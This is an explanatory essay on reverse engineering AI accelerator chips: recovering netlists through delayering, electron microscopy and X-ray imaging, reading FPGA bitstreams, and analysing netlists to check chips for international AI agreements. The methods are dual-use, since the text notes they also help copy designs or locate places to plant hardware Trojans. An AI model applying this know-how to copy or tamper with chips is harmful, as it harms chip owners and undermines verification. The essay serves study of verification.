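# Hardware reverse engineering of AI accelerators and what it could verify

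## Chips, netlists and model weights

Hardware reverse engineering works back from a finished chip to the circuit inside it. An analyst first recovers a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and storage elements and the wires connecting them, and then analyses it to understand what the chip does. Chip companies use the technique to show that a rival has infringed their intellectual property, find out why a part failed and spot counterfeits. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019), in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, call it a universal tool because it also serves people who want to copy a design or learn where they could plant a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuit.

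Hardware reverse engineering may have a new use in checking the chips that run AI models. If states or companies agree on rules for AI, somebody will need to check claims about hardware, such as a claim that a chip keeps an accurate record of the jobs it runs. This raises the questions of what the chip computes and whether someone who does not trust its owner can confirm it. Engineers have worked on the first question for decades, but the second also depends on who chose the chip, who examined it and whether anyone else could repeat the examination.

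*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 peer-reviewed papers, reserves the term hardware reverse engineering for methods that recover and analyse netlists. This excludes side-channel analysis, which infers what a running chip is doing from its power draw or radiation. Timing small test programs can reveal the size or speed of a chip's memories, but it does not produce a list of gates. Sending prompts to a model and studying the replies yields evidence about the model but very little about the chip it runs on. A chip normally survives all of these methods, whereas recovering its netlist generally destroys it, because the analyst has to strip away its layers to see them.

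### From code to silicon

Engineers rarely draw gates. They write code at what they call the register-transfer level, or RTL, which describes how a circuit stores and transforms data. Suppose a designer wants to add two one-bit numbers, *a* and *b*. The largest possible answer is two, which is 10 in binary, so the result needs two digits. In Verilog, a common language for RTL, one line is enough:

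```
{carry, sum} = a + b;
```

Even a reader who has never seen Verilog can guess what this does. A real RTL file also has comments and divides the chip into modules with names such as "memory controller".

Synthesis software then turns the code into gates. In the flow that *AutoEDA* (2025) sets out, the software translates RTL into a network of elementary logic operations, optimises the network for size and speed, and maps it onto standard cells, the foundry's ready-made layouts for small logic functions. The output is the netlist. For the line above it needs only two gates:

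```
inputs:   a, b
outputs:  sum, carry

XOR   g1    in: a, b    out: sum
AND   g2    in: a, b    out: carry
```

A half adder is a circuit that adds two bits, *a* and *b*. An XOR gate produces *sum*, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and an AND gate produces *carry*, which is 1 when both are. If *a* and *b* are both 1, *carry* is 1 and *sum* is 0, which together make 10, the binary for 2.

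The wires in that listing still have the designer's names. A netlist recovered from a chip would look more like this:

```
XOR   g1    in: n1, n2    out: n3
AND   g2    in: n1, n2    out: n4
```

Every gate and connection in the listing is correct, and the circuit would simulate perfectly. But the listing no longer shows that n3 and n4 are two digits of one number, or which digit is higher. The same two gates could belong to a controller that checks whether two switches disagree (n3) and whether both are on (n4). To determine which reading is right, an analyst has to follow n3 and n4 into the rest of the circuit.

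That takes a minute or so with two gates. A simple adder for two 32-bit numbers takes 157, and in a real netlist they sit unlabelled among thousands of others. Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, worked on a netlist of 5,046 gates from a small chip in the iPhone 7, an FPGA, which takes its logic from a configuration file after manufacture. Synthesis had removed the module boundaries. It had also removed the data types, so an integer with a width and an order of digits in the code had become single wires, with no sign of which belonged together. Synthesis software also optimises the circuit by merging logic across modules and copying gates when one signal has to drive many others, and the team deleted 353 duplicate gates before they could read the circuit comfortably. The control logic, which determines what happens to the data and when, was so entangled that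 they often could not separate its parts even by hand.

*Teaching Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Wiesen, Becker and colleagues, 2019) points out that names and comments are lost at the same step. Most of the information about the design's purpose is lost with them. The last difficulty Klix and colleagues list is recovering meaning. Someone who has rebuilt the arithmetic still has to work out what the numbers stand for, which takes knowledge of the field the chip is used in. In the iPhone, the numbers controlled the motor that makes the home button seem to click.

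The next description is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in a file format called GDSII. *OpenLayout* (2026) divides the step from netlist to layout into five parts. The design software marks out regions of the chip, plans the power supply, positions each standard cell, builds the network that carries the clock signal to all storage elements, and routes the remaining wires through the metal layers. In the layout, the wire *carry* is a set of rectangles on one or more layers. The file need not record that these rectangles form a connection, because manufacturing only requires that they touch. Building the clock network also adds buffers that are not in the RTL.

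*HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole chip design flow as "a chain of lossy maps" and tests whether AI agents can reverse it. Its layouts are graded by how much information is missing. At the easiest level the cells still have names, while at the hardest the agent must recognise what each cell does from the shapes of its transistors. The paper treats the step from a layout file to a netlist as mechanical by now, and considers the difficult part to be working out what the netlist means.

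Their agents, however, start from clean digital files. A foundry uses the layout to make masks, then uses the masks to build transistors and stacked metal layers on silicon. Someone who has only the finished chip has no such file, so they begin at the hardest level in *HWRE-Bench* and must first obtain a good picture of each layer. Working back from chip to design therefore involves a physical problem before the netlist and an intellectual one after it, and progress on one does little for the other.

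### What an AI accelerator contains

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as a data-centre GPU or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A neural network consists largely of weighted sums. To compute one output *y* from inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the chip works out

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

and it does this for a great many outputs at once. The numbers *w* are the weights. Training sets them, and they hold nearly everything that distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one of the same shape.

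Most of the computing power therefore sits in matrix units, large blocks of circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes the matrix unit in recent TPUs as a 256 by 256 grid of these circuits, each wired directly to the next so that partial sums pass along the grid without going through memory. A vector unit handles the other arithmetic and a scalar unit handles control. Amazon's first Trainium chip, the example used in *Axon* (2026), divides the work in much the same way. According to NVIDIA's 2026 description, the Rubin GPU has 896 matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, and 336 billion transistors. Even at a hundred transistors per gate, its netlist would be more than half a million times the size of the iPhone netlist.

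Accelerator memory comes in two main kinds. SRAM is fast memory on the chip, available only in small amounts. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, holds far more and sits in stacks beside the chip in the same package. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 384 megabytes on the chip and 288 gigabytes of HBM for Google's TPU 8i, a ratio of 1 to 750. Not every accelerator has both kinds. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) includes a Groq chip that has only on-chip SRAM.

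Accelerators also have fast links to one another because large models and training runs need many chips. Google connects up to 9,600 of its TPU 8t chips in a single unit. A chip that an inspector removes from such a system may have been working on only part of a model.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the security system of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, which does no AI arithmetic and contains several small processors. One starts early and checks NVIDIA's digital signature on firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The host computer sends the GPU some of this firmware at start-up. Another processor has sole access to an identity key, unique to each chip, which the manufacturer burned into fuses. Attestation relies on this key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a process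 in which the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a remote party can check before trusting the machine.

Public documents do not explain these parts well. Gu and colleagues pieced their account together from patents and from traffic they intercepted between NVIDIA's software and the chip. They had to leave some points open. For example, a conference talk and NVIDIA's patents assigned attestation to different processors.

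A netlist would not capture everything in the security system. Two H100s can share one circuit design and still have different keys in their fuses. Firmware loaded from outside at start-up would also be missing, although the netlist would include the processor that runs it.

### How the weights reach the chip

The same goes for the weights of a model on a general-purpose accelerator. They begin as a file in storage. In Google Cloud's account of a TPU, the host computer sends data to the chip, which stores it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chip loads weights from HBM into the matrix unit and then passes the input data through. On-chip memory is too small for a large model, so the chip loads the weights piece by piece. As *How to Think About TPUs* illustrates, it uses each piece for several batches of input before loading the next.

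A Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, enough for at most 576 billion weights at four bits each. At its peak rate of 22 terabytes per second, it could read all of that memory about 76 times a second. NVIDIA says this speed is needed for text generation, in which the weights have to move from memory to the computing units repeatedly as the model produces its answer.

Running a different model on an accelerator doesn't change its circuit. The weights are held in HBM, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so even a complete and correct netlist would include every multiplier but none of the weights. The exceptions are a few chips that have one model's weights built into their manufactured structure. A general-purpose accelerator computes whatever matrix arithmetic its software specifies. The more interesting questions concern the rest of the chip, such as whether the security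 processors do what the maker claims and whether the circuit contains anything the maker left out of its account.

### Prover and verifier

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security for the parties to such a check. The prover makes a claim, here about its chips, and the verifier tests it. The prover may be a company or a government, and it may be lying. The verifier may be a government body or a third party.

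Baker and colleagues argue that it is not enough for the verifier to ignore the hardware and test the prover's AI products. Such tests miss any system that the prover keeps from the public, and a dishonest prover might recognise a test and answer it differently from ordinary use. The researchers instead propose six largely independent layers of verification, one of which relies on security features inside the chips that could log and attest to what the chips do.

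The signature on an attestation report leads back to the manufacturer. A verifier who suspects the manufacturer, or the government behind it, learns little from a valid signature if the circuit that produced it might not match the published design. Klix and colleagues set out to discover what the circuit in the iPhone computed, whereas a verifier starts with a claim about the circuit and has to check the chip against it. In some of the tasks that Zhou and colleagues set their AI agents, the agent similarly receives a specification and a circuit with planted defects, and has to expose each defect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and then confirm, on a small number of randomly selected chips, that the factory built what the design specifies. Baker and colleagues list the technical core of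 that idea, determining whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the code that is supposed to describe it, among the open research problems.

Even an honest prover has reason to protect the code and the scan, because both are trade secrets. A verifier who holds them has much of what a competitor would need to copy the chip.

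## How a netlist is recovered from a chip

To compare a chip with the code that supposedly describes it, a verifier first needs a netlist recovered from the chip. Karadağ and colleagues divide the recovery into five stages: preparing the sample, imaging it, assembling the images, recognising the features in them and extracting the netlist. The process starts with a packaged chip and produces a file like the half adder's two-line listing, though it may run to millions of lines. Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so an early mistake can end up in the final file, where it looks like any other gate or wire.

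### Taking the chip apart

A chip comes in a package, a protective shell that also connects it to the circuit board. The chip's circuit is on a die, a thin piece of silicon inside the package, and some packages hold several dies under one metal lid. Sample preparation starts with removing the package without damaging the die.

The analyst then often sacrifices one copy of the chip by cutting down through its layers. According to *CRESS* (2026), which studies how vulnerable chips are to reverse engineering, the cut edge reveals the technology node, the materials and the dimensions of the layers. The analyst needs these measurements to take the layers off a second copy without removing too much.

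The transistors lie at the bottom of a chip. Above them are layers of metal wires, joined by small vertical connections called vias. During delayering, the analyst exposes the top layer, takes pictures of it, removes it and continues with the one below. Removing a layer destroys it, so it can't be photographed again later.

These surfaces have to be flat, which is difficult because a die is so much wider than its layers are thick. A 100-nanometre layer on a die one centimetre wide is like a one-millimetre film on a football pitch. If the removal is uneven, leftover material still covers one part of the surface while another part has already lost its wires. Fyrbiak and colleagues warn that a single scratch from a speck of dust can ruin a sample.

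They also mention that an analyst who cares about only one region of the chip can keep that region flat and neglect the rest. This works for studying, say, a particular memory controller whose rough location is known, but a verifier checking the chip for anything undeclared has to examine all of it.

### Taking the pictures

The features of a modern chip are too small for an optical microscope, so analysts use a scanning electron microscope (SEM). It sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface to produce a greyscale image, in which metal typically appears bright and the insulation around it dark. Each image covers only a small part of a layer, so the microscope images the die as a grid of tiles. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker et al., 2026) reports that this often produces hundreds of gigabytes of images, and that preparation and imaging can take weeks to months.

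Noise and distortion in the images can make two neighbouring wires appear to touch. Residue from delayering can collect electric charge under the beam and spoil the image. Image quality also depends on the microscope settings, and Karadağ and colleagues note that the best settings differ between instruments even for the same layer of the same chip. An analyst who notices a bad image only after removing the layer cannot retake it.

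### From pictures to gates

Next, software assembles the image tiles by sliding overlapping neighbours against each other until their shared strips match. Tiny errors at each seam add up across a long row, so better methods adjust many tiles at once. The software then stacks the layers by finding corresponding points on adjacent ones and warping one image to fit the other.

Aligning the images of the layers produces a three-dimensional map in which each via lies directly above the wire it touches. If two layers are misaligned by the distance between neighbouring wires, the vias land on the wrong wires, even though each image looks good on its own.

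The fourth stage, recognition, turns the greyscale images into labelled shapes. In the metal layers, software marks every pixel as wire or background and locates the vias. The transistor layer contains many copies of the same standard cells. The XOR gate from the half adder, for example, might occur thousands of times. Fyrbiak and colleagues explain that an analyst has to identify each type of cell and work out its function only once, after which software can find the other copies by their appearance. Some researchers instead have the software identify individual transistors.

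Chips look very different from one another, and so do the layers of a single chip. A model trained to recognise wires on one chip or layer often fails on another, so researchers commonly label some images of each new layer by hand and retrain the model. Gates can also be hard to identify, because cells with different functions can look the same. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found such cells in images of chips from all four nodes they examined, from 90 nm to 28 nm, with the problem worst at 28 nm.

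In the last stage, netlist extraction, the software follows each wire through the vias from layer to layer and records which gates it connects. If the recognition stage identified transistors rather than cells, the software also has to work out which groups of transistors form gates such as AND or XOR. Errors from earlier stages carry over into the netlist.

### How a speck of dust becomes a connection

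Suppose a speck of dust lies across the gap between n1 and n2, the two input wires of the half adder. The recognition software classifies the speck as metal, and the extraction software then records one wire where the chip has two. With the inputs joined in the netlist, the XOR gate always outputs 0 and the AND gate passes its input on. The netlist does not describe an adder, although the software identified both gates correctly.

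An error like this is usually detectable because two parts of the circuit now drive the same wire. Designers normally avoid this, so a consistency check can flag the spot. A break in a wire is also detectable, because it leaves a gate with an input that nothing drives. Karadağ and colleagues suggest that some errors may be easier to repair in the netlist than in the images, and they want researchers to work out which.

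Other errors produce a legal circuit that behaves differently from the chip. This happens if the software swaps two wires, or mistakes an XOR gate for an XNOR gate, which gives the opposite output. These errors are a particular concern for a verifier because they could make a chip that follows its published design appear to depart from it, or could hide a real departure.

Gehrmann and colleagues measured how often software identifies wires incorrectly. They adapted an image model from Meta, named the result SAMSEM, and tested it on SEM images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with nodes from about 200 nm down to 20 nm. They counted electrically significant differences, which are wires wrongly joined or broken, wires the software reported that do not exist, and wires it missed. They trained several methods on seven of the chips and tested them on new images of the same seven, which showed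 36,413 wires.

| Method | Pixels labelled correctly | Circuit errors | Errors per 100 wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSEM | 97.2% | 263 | 0.72 |
| SAMSEM, small patches only | 95.4% | 286 | 0.78 |
| U-Net | 96.6% | 1,618 | 4.44 |
| SAMIC | 96.1% | 2,178 | 5.98 |

U-Net, a widely used image-recognition network, labelled more pixels correctly than the small-patch version of SAMSEM but made more than five times as many circuit errors. Pixel accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing between them because misjudging the edge of a wire can mislabel thousands of pixels without changing any connection, while a few wrong pixels in a narrow gap can make two separate wires appear connected.

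Some errors came from the software rather than the sample. SAMSEM's underlying model accepts only fairly small images, and shrinking a large SEM image to fit made closely spaced wires merge. Cutting the image into patches solved that, but the model then marked nonexistent wires on patches that were nearly all metal or all background. The final system runs the model on both the shrunken image and the patches, then chooses between the two results for each patch. If neither looks usable, it prompts for manual inspection.

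The researchers also tested SAMSEM on the seven chips it had not seen in training. Its pixel accuracy barely fell, to 95.9%, but its error rate rose almost eightfold, to 5.53 errors per 100 wires. The best earlier method they tried made 22.25. Their images of these chips were poorer, and some of the worst results came from damage during sample preparation. In one image, it had torn out some of the vias, and in others it had removed wires and left only their outlines.

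The team also trained SAMSEM to avoid wrong connections as well as wrong pixels. This cut errors on familiar chips from 323 to 263. On unfamiliar chips, errors rose from 789 to 838, because the software broke more additional wires than it avoided joining by mistake. Training on more varied chips helped more reliably, and the benefit had not levelled off by the seventh chip.

A version of SAMSEM trained on all 14 chips made 0.62 errors per 100 wires. At that rate, a layer with a million wires would contain about 6,200 errors. This excludes mistakes in the vias or gates, which SAMSEM does not try to recognise. The error rate is somewhat uncertain because Gehrmann and colleagues had no design files for the chips. They instead compared the software's output with labels that people had checked by hand, and those people sometimes could not tell whether two wires touched.

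A second copy of the chip helps reveal errors caused by dust, which is unlikely to land in the same place twice, so a connection that appears in only one copy is suspect. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several copies, because an analyst cannot undo a mistake in preparation and the initial cross-section may already have used one up. The comparison works only if the copies contain the same circuit. An engineer who bought them in a shop can reasonably assume that they do, but a verifier may not be able to.

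### The gap to current chips

Most of the published work concerns old chips. Karadağ and colleagues plotted the smallest node in each of 40 papers on recovering netlists from chips. Most fall between 180 nm and 28 nm, nodes that manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers deal with FinFETs, transistors which have a raised, fin-shaped channel and let manufacturers go to 22 nm and below from around 2012. None deals with gate-all-around transistors, which have a gate that completely surrounds the channel and arrived around 2022.

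The true gap may be smaller. Another 39 papers do not disclose their node, and the survey excluded technical reports and anything not in English. Capable groups also have good reasons not to publish. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues say that practical use is concentrated in national security and in checking supply chains. Fyrbiak and colleagues also mention companies that offer reverse engineering on demand. The published record is therefore a lower bound on what can be done, and a government laboratory could be far ahead of it.

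NVIDIA's Rubin GPU is far beyond anything in that record. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes it on a 3 nm process, which still uses FinFETs. Its 336 billion transistors are mainly on two computing dies, each close to the largest size that chip-making machines can print in one piece, about eight square centimetres. The package also holds stacks of HBM dies. An analyst would have to separate the dies and then keep a very large one flat while removing each layer.

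The amount of image data would also be a problem, but probably a manageable one. At five nanometres per pixel, one layer of one computing die would take 32 trillion pixels, or 32 terabytes at one byte each. SAMSEM takes 0.92 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 to process a patch of 512 by 512 pixels, so marking the wires in that layer would take one H100 about three and a half years, or a hundred of them about two weeks. An organisation with the money to inspect accelerators could presumably get access to that many. However, more computing power would not help keep the die flat, and nobody has published SAMSEM's error rate on a 3 nm chip.

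### Looking inside with X-rays

X-rays can penetrate a chip, so the verifier could in principle image its layers without removing them, and might even be able to give the chip back. In X-ray tomography, as in a hospital CT scan, the instrument takes pictures from many angles and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional image. However, no available X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show the smallest parts of a modern chip.

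Ptychography does not need such a lens. The instrument moves the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps the last. At each step, a detector records the pattern of X-rays scattered by the sample. Because the spots overlap, each part of the sample contributes to several patterns, and an algorithm can work out which structure would have produced all of them.

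The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a record resolution of four nanometres. The institute, in Switzerland, runs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Its researchers had reached 15 nanometres in 2017 but could not improve on that. They eventually found that the beam wobbled slightly during each exposure, which blurred the image. They replaced each long exposure with many short ones, sorted these by the position of the beam and added together those that matched.

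The method did not destroy the sample, but the researchers had cut that sample, a piece less than five micrometres across, out of a commercial chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that imaging it took 40 hours. Even if each piece were a full five micrometres square, one square centimetre of chip would yield four million of them, and imaging them one after another would take more than 18,000 years. According to Physics Today, an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce the 40 hours to one. Imaging the square centimetre would then take about 450 years.

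The Paul Scherrer Institute developed laminography, a related technique for flat samples that tilts the chip in the beam and images it without cutting out a tiny piece. Researchers there used it to image a region about 40 micrometres across on a 16 nm FinFET chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm, which took about two days. They still had to thin the silicon underneath the circuit first.

Tilting also has a drawback, because the X-rays never pass through the chip from certain directions and the image lacks the information those directions would have supplied. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used 2,000 scans of a 16 nm chip for its reference image, which was still ambiguous in the depth direction. This ambiguity matters for netlist recovery because depth shows whether a via joins two wires on different layers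 or stops short.

The RAVEN programme at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, aimed to image every layer of a 10 nm chip, over one square centimetre, in less than 25 days. At the pace of the Swiss laminography measurement, the same area would take over 400 years. The published results described here are thousands of times too slow to meet the RAVEN target, though an intelligence agency might not publish its best results.

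Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who set the four-nanometre record, write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that high-resolution X-ray methods are too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They propose to save time by exploiting the regular, layered structure of chips. New equipment should also help. *The PtychoProbe Beamline* describes an instrument at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron in the United States, that was due to open to users in mid-2026. Its designers expect it to focus X-rays to less than ten nanometres and to map areas of one square centimetre, but only in two dimensions.

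Few verifiers have a synchrotron, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has modified an electron microscope into an X-ray imaging instrument that fits in a laboratory. The microscope's beam strikes a thin layer of metal on the back of the sample, making the metal give off X-rays from a very small spot. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (2022) demonstrated the instrument on features 160 nanometres wide in six layers of a chip.

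Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, replaced the slow original detector and cut the time to image the same region, about 1,200 cubic micrometres, from about 240 hours to just over ten. They think they could have done it in under two hours with similar image quality. The resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres was enough for their chip, which came from the 130 nm node. They had thinned the chip to six circuit layers before imaging it.

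Analysts therefore cannot yet inspect an accelerator with X-rays and return it in working order. X-rays may be more useful for close spot checks of small regions where electron microscope images leave doubt.

### Netlists from FPGAs

An FPGA is a large array of general-purpose logic elements, and its configuration file, the bitstream, sets what each one does and how they connect. Most FPGAs keep this configuration in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so the system has to load the bitstream again every time it starts. Anyone who can obtain and read the file can recover the netlist without opening the chip, which avoids the problems of damaged layers and dust.

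Manufacturers do not publish what most of the bits mean, so researchers work it out by experiment. They use the manufacturer's software to create a simple design and its bitstream, change one element of the design, create a second bitstream and see which bits differ. After many repetitions they have a map from bits to logic elements and switches. Because the array is regular, they can often work out the pattern for one element and apply it to thousands of others. Encryption, where the manufacturer offers it, is a separate barrier.

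Software can use this map to convert a bitstream into a netlist. Many of the logic elements are small lookup tables that store an output for each combination of inputs. A table that holds 0, 1, 1, 0 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 is an XOR gate, and the software can read this directly from the bits. It then traces the wires by following the switches that the bitstream turns on. An unused element can look exactly like a used one in its default configuration, so the software has to check the surrounding elements to tell which it is.

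Karadağ and colleagues question how complete these maps are. They list 16 studies, most of which report 100% accuracy, but often on very small tests. In one study, the test was an adder for three-bit numbers. Researchers can learn little from such a test about the specialised blocks on a modern FPGA, such as those for signal processing or fast links to other chips. Thirteen of the 16 studies cover only AMD devices, and many rely on a design tool that AMD stopped developing in 2013. Its successor does not give researchers the same control over individual elements.

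They found no peer-reviewed, publicly available tool that can recover an arbitrary netlist from a bitstream. The only usable options are open-source projects such as Project X-Ray and IceStorm, which are incomplete and cover only particular device families. Recovery can still work well on a suitable device, as it did for the iPhone netlist that Klix and colleagues analysed, which came from an FPGA.

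Recovering a netlist from a bitstream does not help with a GPU or a TPU, whose main circuits are fixed at the factory. For an FPGA, the bitstream describes only the configuration. A verifier who also suspects the underlying silicon, including the circuit that loads and checks the bitstream, would still have to take a chip apart.

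## How analysts work out what a netlist computes

An analyst can simulate and even copy a netlist without knowing what it does, whether the netlist comes from microscope images or a bitstream. In their survey, Karadağ and colleagues divide the work of understanding a netlist into four steps. Partitioning groups related gates. Module identification determines what each group does, such as adding two numbers. Algorithmic recovery determines when each module acts and on what data, producing something like a program. Interpretation, which they call "sensemaking", explains what the program is for.

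Analysts go back and forth between these steps. Once they recognise an adder, for example, they know that its input wires carry two numbers, which helps them sort the gates that drive those wires.

### Sorting the gates

A variable that holds a 32-bit number in the RTL becomes 32 flip-flops in the netlist, each of which stores one bit. Analysts can regroup them into a register because a circuit usually handles all bits of a number the same way. One control signal controls when all 32 flip-flops store a new value, and their outputs usually lead to the same next register. DANA, a program that Klix and colleagues used on the iPhone netlist, groups flip-flops by these shared connections.

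Analysts also have to work out the order of the bits. In an adder, the carry passes from the lowest bit to the highest, so analysts can read the order from the wiring. Klix and colleagues wrote software that copies this order from the adders to the registers connected to them, then on to the next modules. It ordered 605 of 843 groups of wires in the iPhone netlist.

Connections and placement can help analysts find larger modules. Gates within a module tend to have more connections to one another than to the rest of the circuit, and design software tends to place them close together on the chip.

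Control logic is harder to find because its bits are not alike. It is often a state machine, which consists of a register that holds the current state (say, "idle", "reading" or "writing") and gates that compute the next one. The next state depends on the current state, so the wires form a loop from the register through the gates and back. Many methods search for small, separate loops like this. The search failed on the iPhone netlist because feedback connected more than 5,000 gates into one large group.

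Analysts can do much of this work in HAL, an open-source program that Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (*HAL*, 2025) describe as the only publicly maintained tool for netlist reverse engineering. HAL draws the netlist as a graph and lets the analyst group gates into modules, run scripts and simulate parts of the circuit. *Highway to HAL* (2019), released with the program, explains that treating a netlist as a graph lets analysts use general graph algorithms to find control logic and module boundaries. Plug-ins recover registers, recognise arithmetic and search for encryption circuits. At least 23 academic publications have used HAL.

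Speith and colleagues illustrate the process with an encryption circuit that contains a hardware Trojan. One plug-in finds the encryption circuit within a larger chip, and another recovers its registers and shows how they connect. In a sound design, the registers holding the secret key and the unencrypted text should have no direct connection to the encrypted output. In this circuit they do, which suggests that it leaks the key when a certain text arrives. The analyst then traces the suspicious wires by hand to confirm the leak.

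The Trojan is a prepared example that comes with HAL, and the researchers report no detection rate. The method also depends on knowing what a sound encryption circuit looks like, and an analyst has no such reference for an accelerator's undocumented control logic.

### Recognising the modules

The traditional way to identify a module is to compare it with a library of known ones. Comparing the wiring gate by gate often fails, because synthesis software can build the same adder in many ways. Comparing what the circuits compute avoids this problem, but as Fyrbiak and colleagues note, the analyst first has to find out which wire of the unknown circuit corresponds to which input of the known one. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 64 input wires, which could be in any of about 10⁸⁹ orders.

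The wires differ in their effects: the lowest bit of a number can affect every digit of the sum, because a carry may travel all the way up, while the highest bit usually affects only one. Klix and colleagues use such differences to narrow down the possible orders of the wires, then check them with a solver, a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample. On six test designs, each built for two makes of FPGA, this method confirmed the function of 94% of the carry chains, the linked gates that pass carries along. It accounted for 1% to 91% of the storage-free gates, with high shares in signal-processing circuits and low shares in processors, which contain more control logic.

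*GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) uses a graph neural network, which learns from labelled examples and does not require an exact match. The network starts with a short numerical description of each gate, including how many gates of each type lie within two steps of it and whether it connects to the outside of the circuit. It then combines each gate's description with those of its neighbours. After several rounds, the description reflects the surrounding circuit, and the network uses it to label the gate, for example as "adder" or "multiplier".

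The largest dataset had 37 circuits with 104,727 gates, and almost all of the gates were used for training. The network correctly labelled 98.87% of the 6,538 gates held back for testing. A simpler method that used the same gate descriptions, but did not combine each gate's description with its neighbours', correctly labelled 81.43%. The most common mistake was to label part of a multiplier as an adder, which is understandable because multipliers contain adders.

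Alrahis and colleagues report an average accuracy of 98.82% across nine datasets. That average excludes their circuits with storage, such as counters and state machines, where accuracy was 88% on only 72 test gates. They generated most of the circuits themselves, and they assume that the analyst has a high-level description of the target and can build suitable training examples from it. A verifier might get that description from the prover. But the network has to give every gate one of the labels it was trained on, so gates in a module that the description left out would also get one of those labels.

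### Proving what a module does

A label is still a guess. Suppose an analyst finds these five gates and suspects that they form a full adder, which adds three bits:

```
XOR   g1    in: n1, n2    out: n4
XOR   g2    in: n4, n3    out: n5
AND   g3    in: n4, n3    out: n6
AND   g4    in: n1, n2    out: n7
OR    g5    in: n6, n7    out: n8
```

If the guess is right, n8 is the higher digit of the two-digit answer and n5 is the lower one. Three input bits allow only eight cases, so the analyst can try them all.

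| n1 | n2 | n3 | n8 | n5 | Value of n8 n5 | n1 + n2 + n3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns agree in every row, which proves that the circuit is a full adder. Proving that two circuits give the same outputs for all inputs is called equivalence checking. Here the formula n1 + n2 + n3 serves as the second circuit.

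The proof covers only what the circuit computes, so it would still hold if g5 were an XOR gate. The table would be the same, because n6 and n7 are never both 1. This is useful because synthesis software constantly replaces gates with others that do the same job. If g4 were an OR gate, however, the answer would be wrong for the inputs 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, and someone who tested only the other six combinations would miss the error.

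The 157-gate adder for two 32-bit numbers is a half adder followed by 31 full adders. A circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Random tests are quick but could easily miss an error that appears for only a few inputs.

Algebra can avoid trying them all. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, treat bits as the ordinary numbers 0 and 1 and gates as arithmetic. An AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* then computes *ab*, and an XOR gate computes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. In a half adder, the carry counts double, so the value of the output is

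(*a* + *b* − 2*ab*) + 2*ab* = *a* + *b*

and no table is necessary. The same idea works for a chain of full adders. If *s* stands for a digit of the sum and *c* for a carry, the two lowest digits satisfy

*s*₀ + 2*c*₁ = *a*₀ + *b*₀ + *c*₀

*s*₁ + 2*c*₂ = *a*₁ + *b*₁ + *c*₁

Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first puts 2*c*₁ on both sides, so it cancels. The resulting equation shows that the circuit adds two-digit numbers correctly. Repeating the step for all 64 digits proves that the whole chain adds correctly. The analyst has to check 64 full adders with eight rows each, or 512 rows in total.

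This shortcut depends on finding the full adders. When synthesis has mixed them with other logic, analysts often use a solver to search for an input on which the two circuits' outputs differ. The solver sets some of the input bits and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it rules out every input that shares the bits responsible. A contradiction that involves only ten of 128 bits rules out 2¹¹⁸ inputs. If the solver rules out every input, the circuits are equivalent.

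An equivalence check may run out of time before it shows whether two circuits are equivalent. Tang and colleagues point out that WolFEx, an earlier tool, reports two circuits as equivalent if it finds no difference within the time limit. A verifier should treat such a result as inconclusive.

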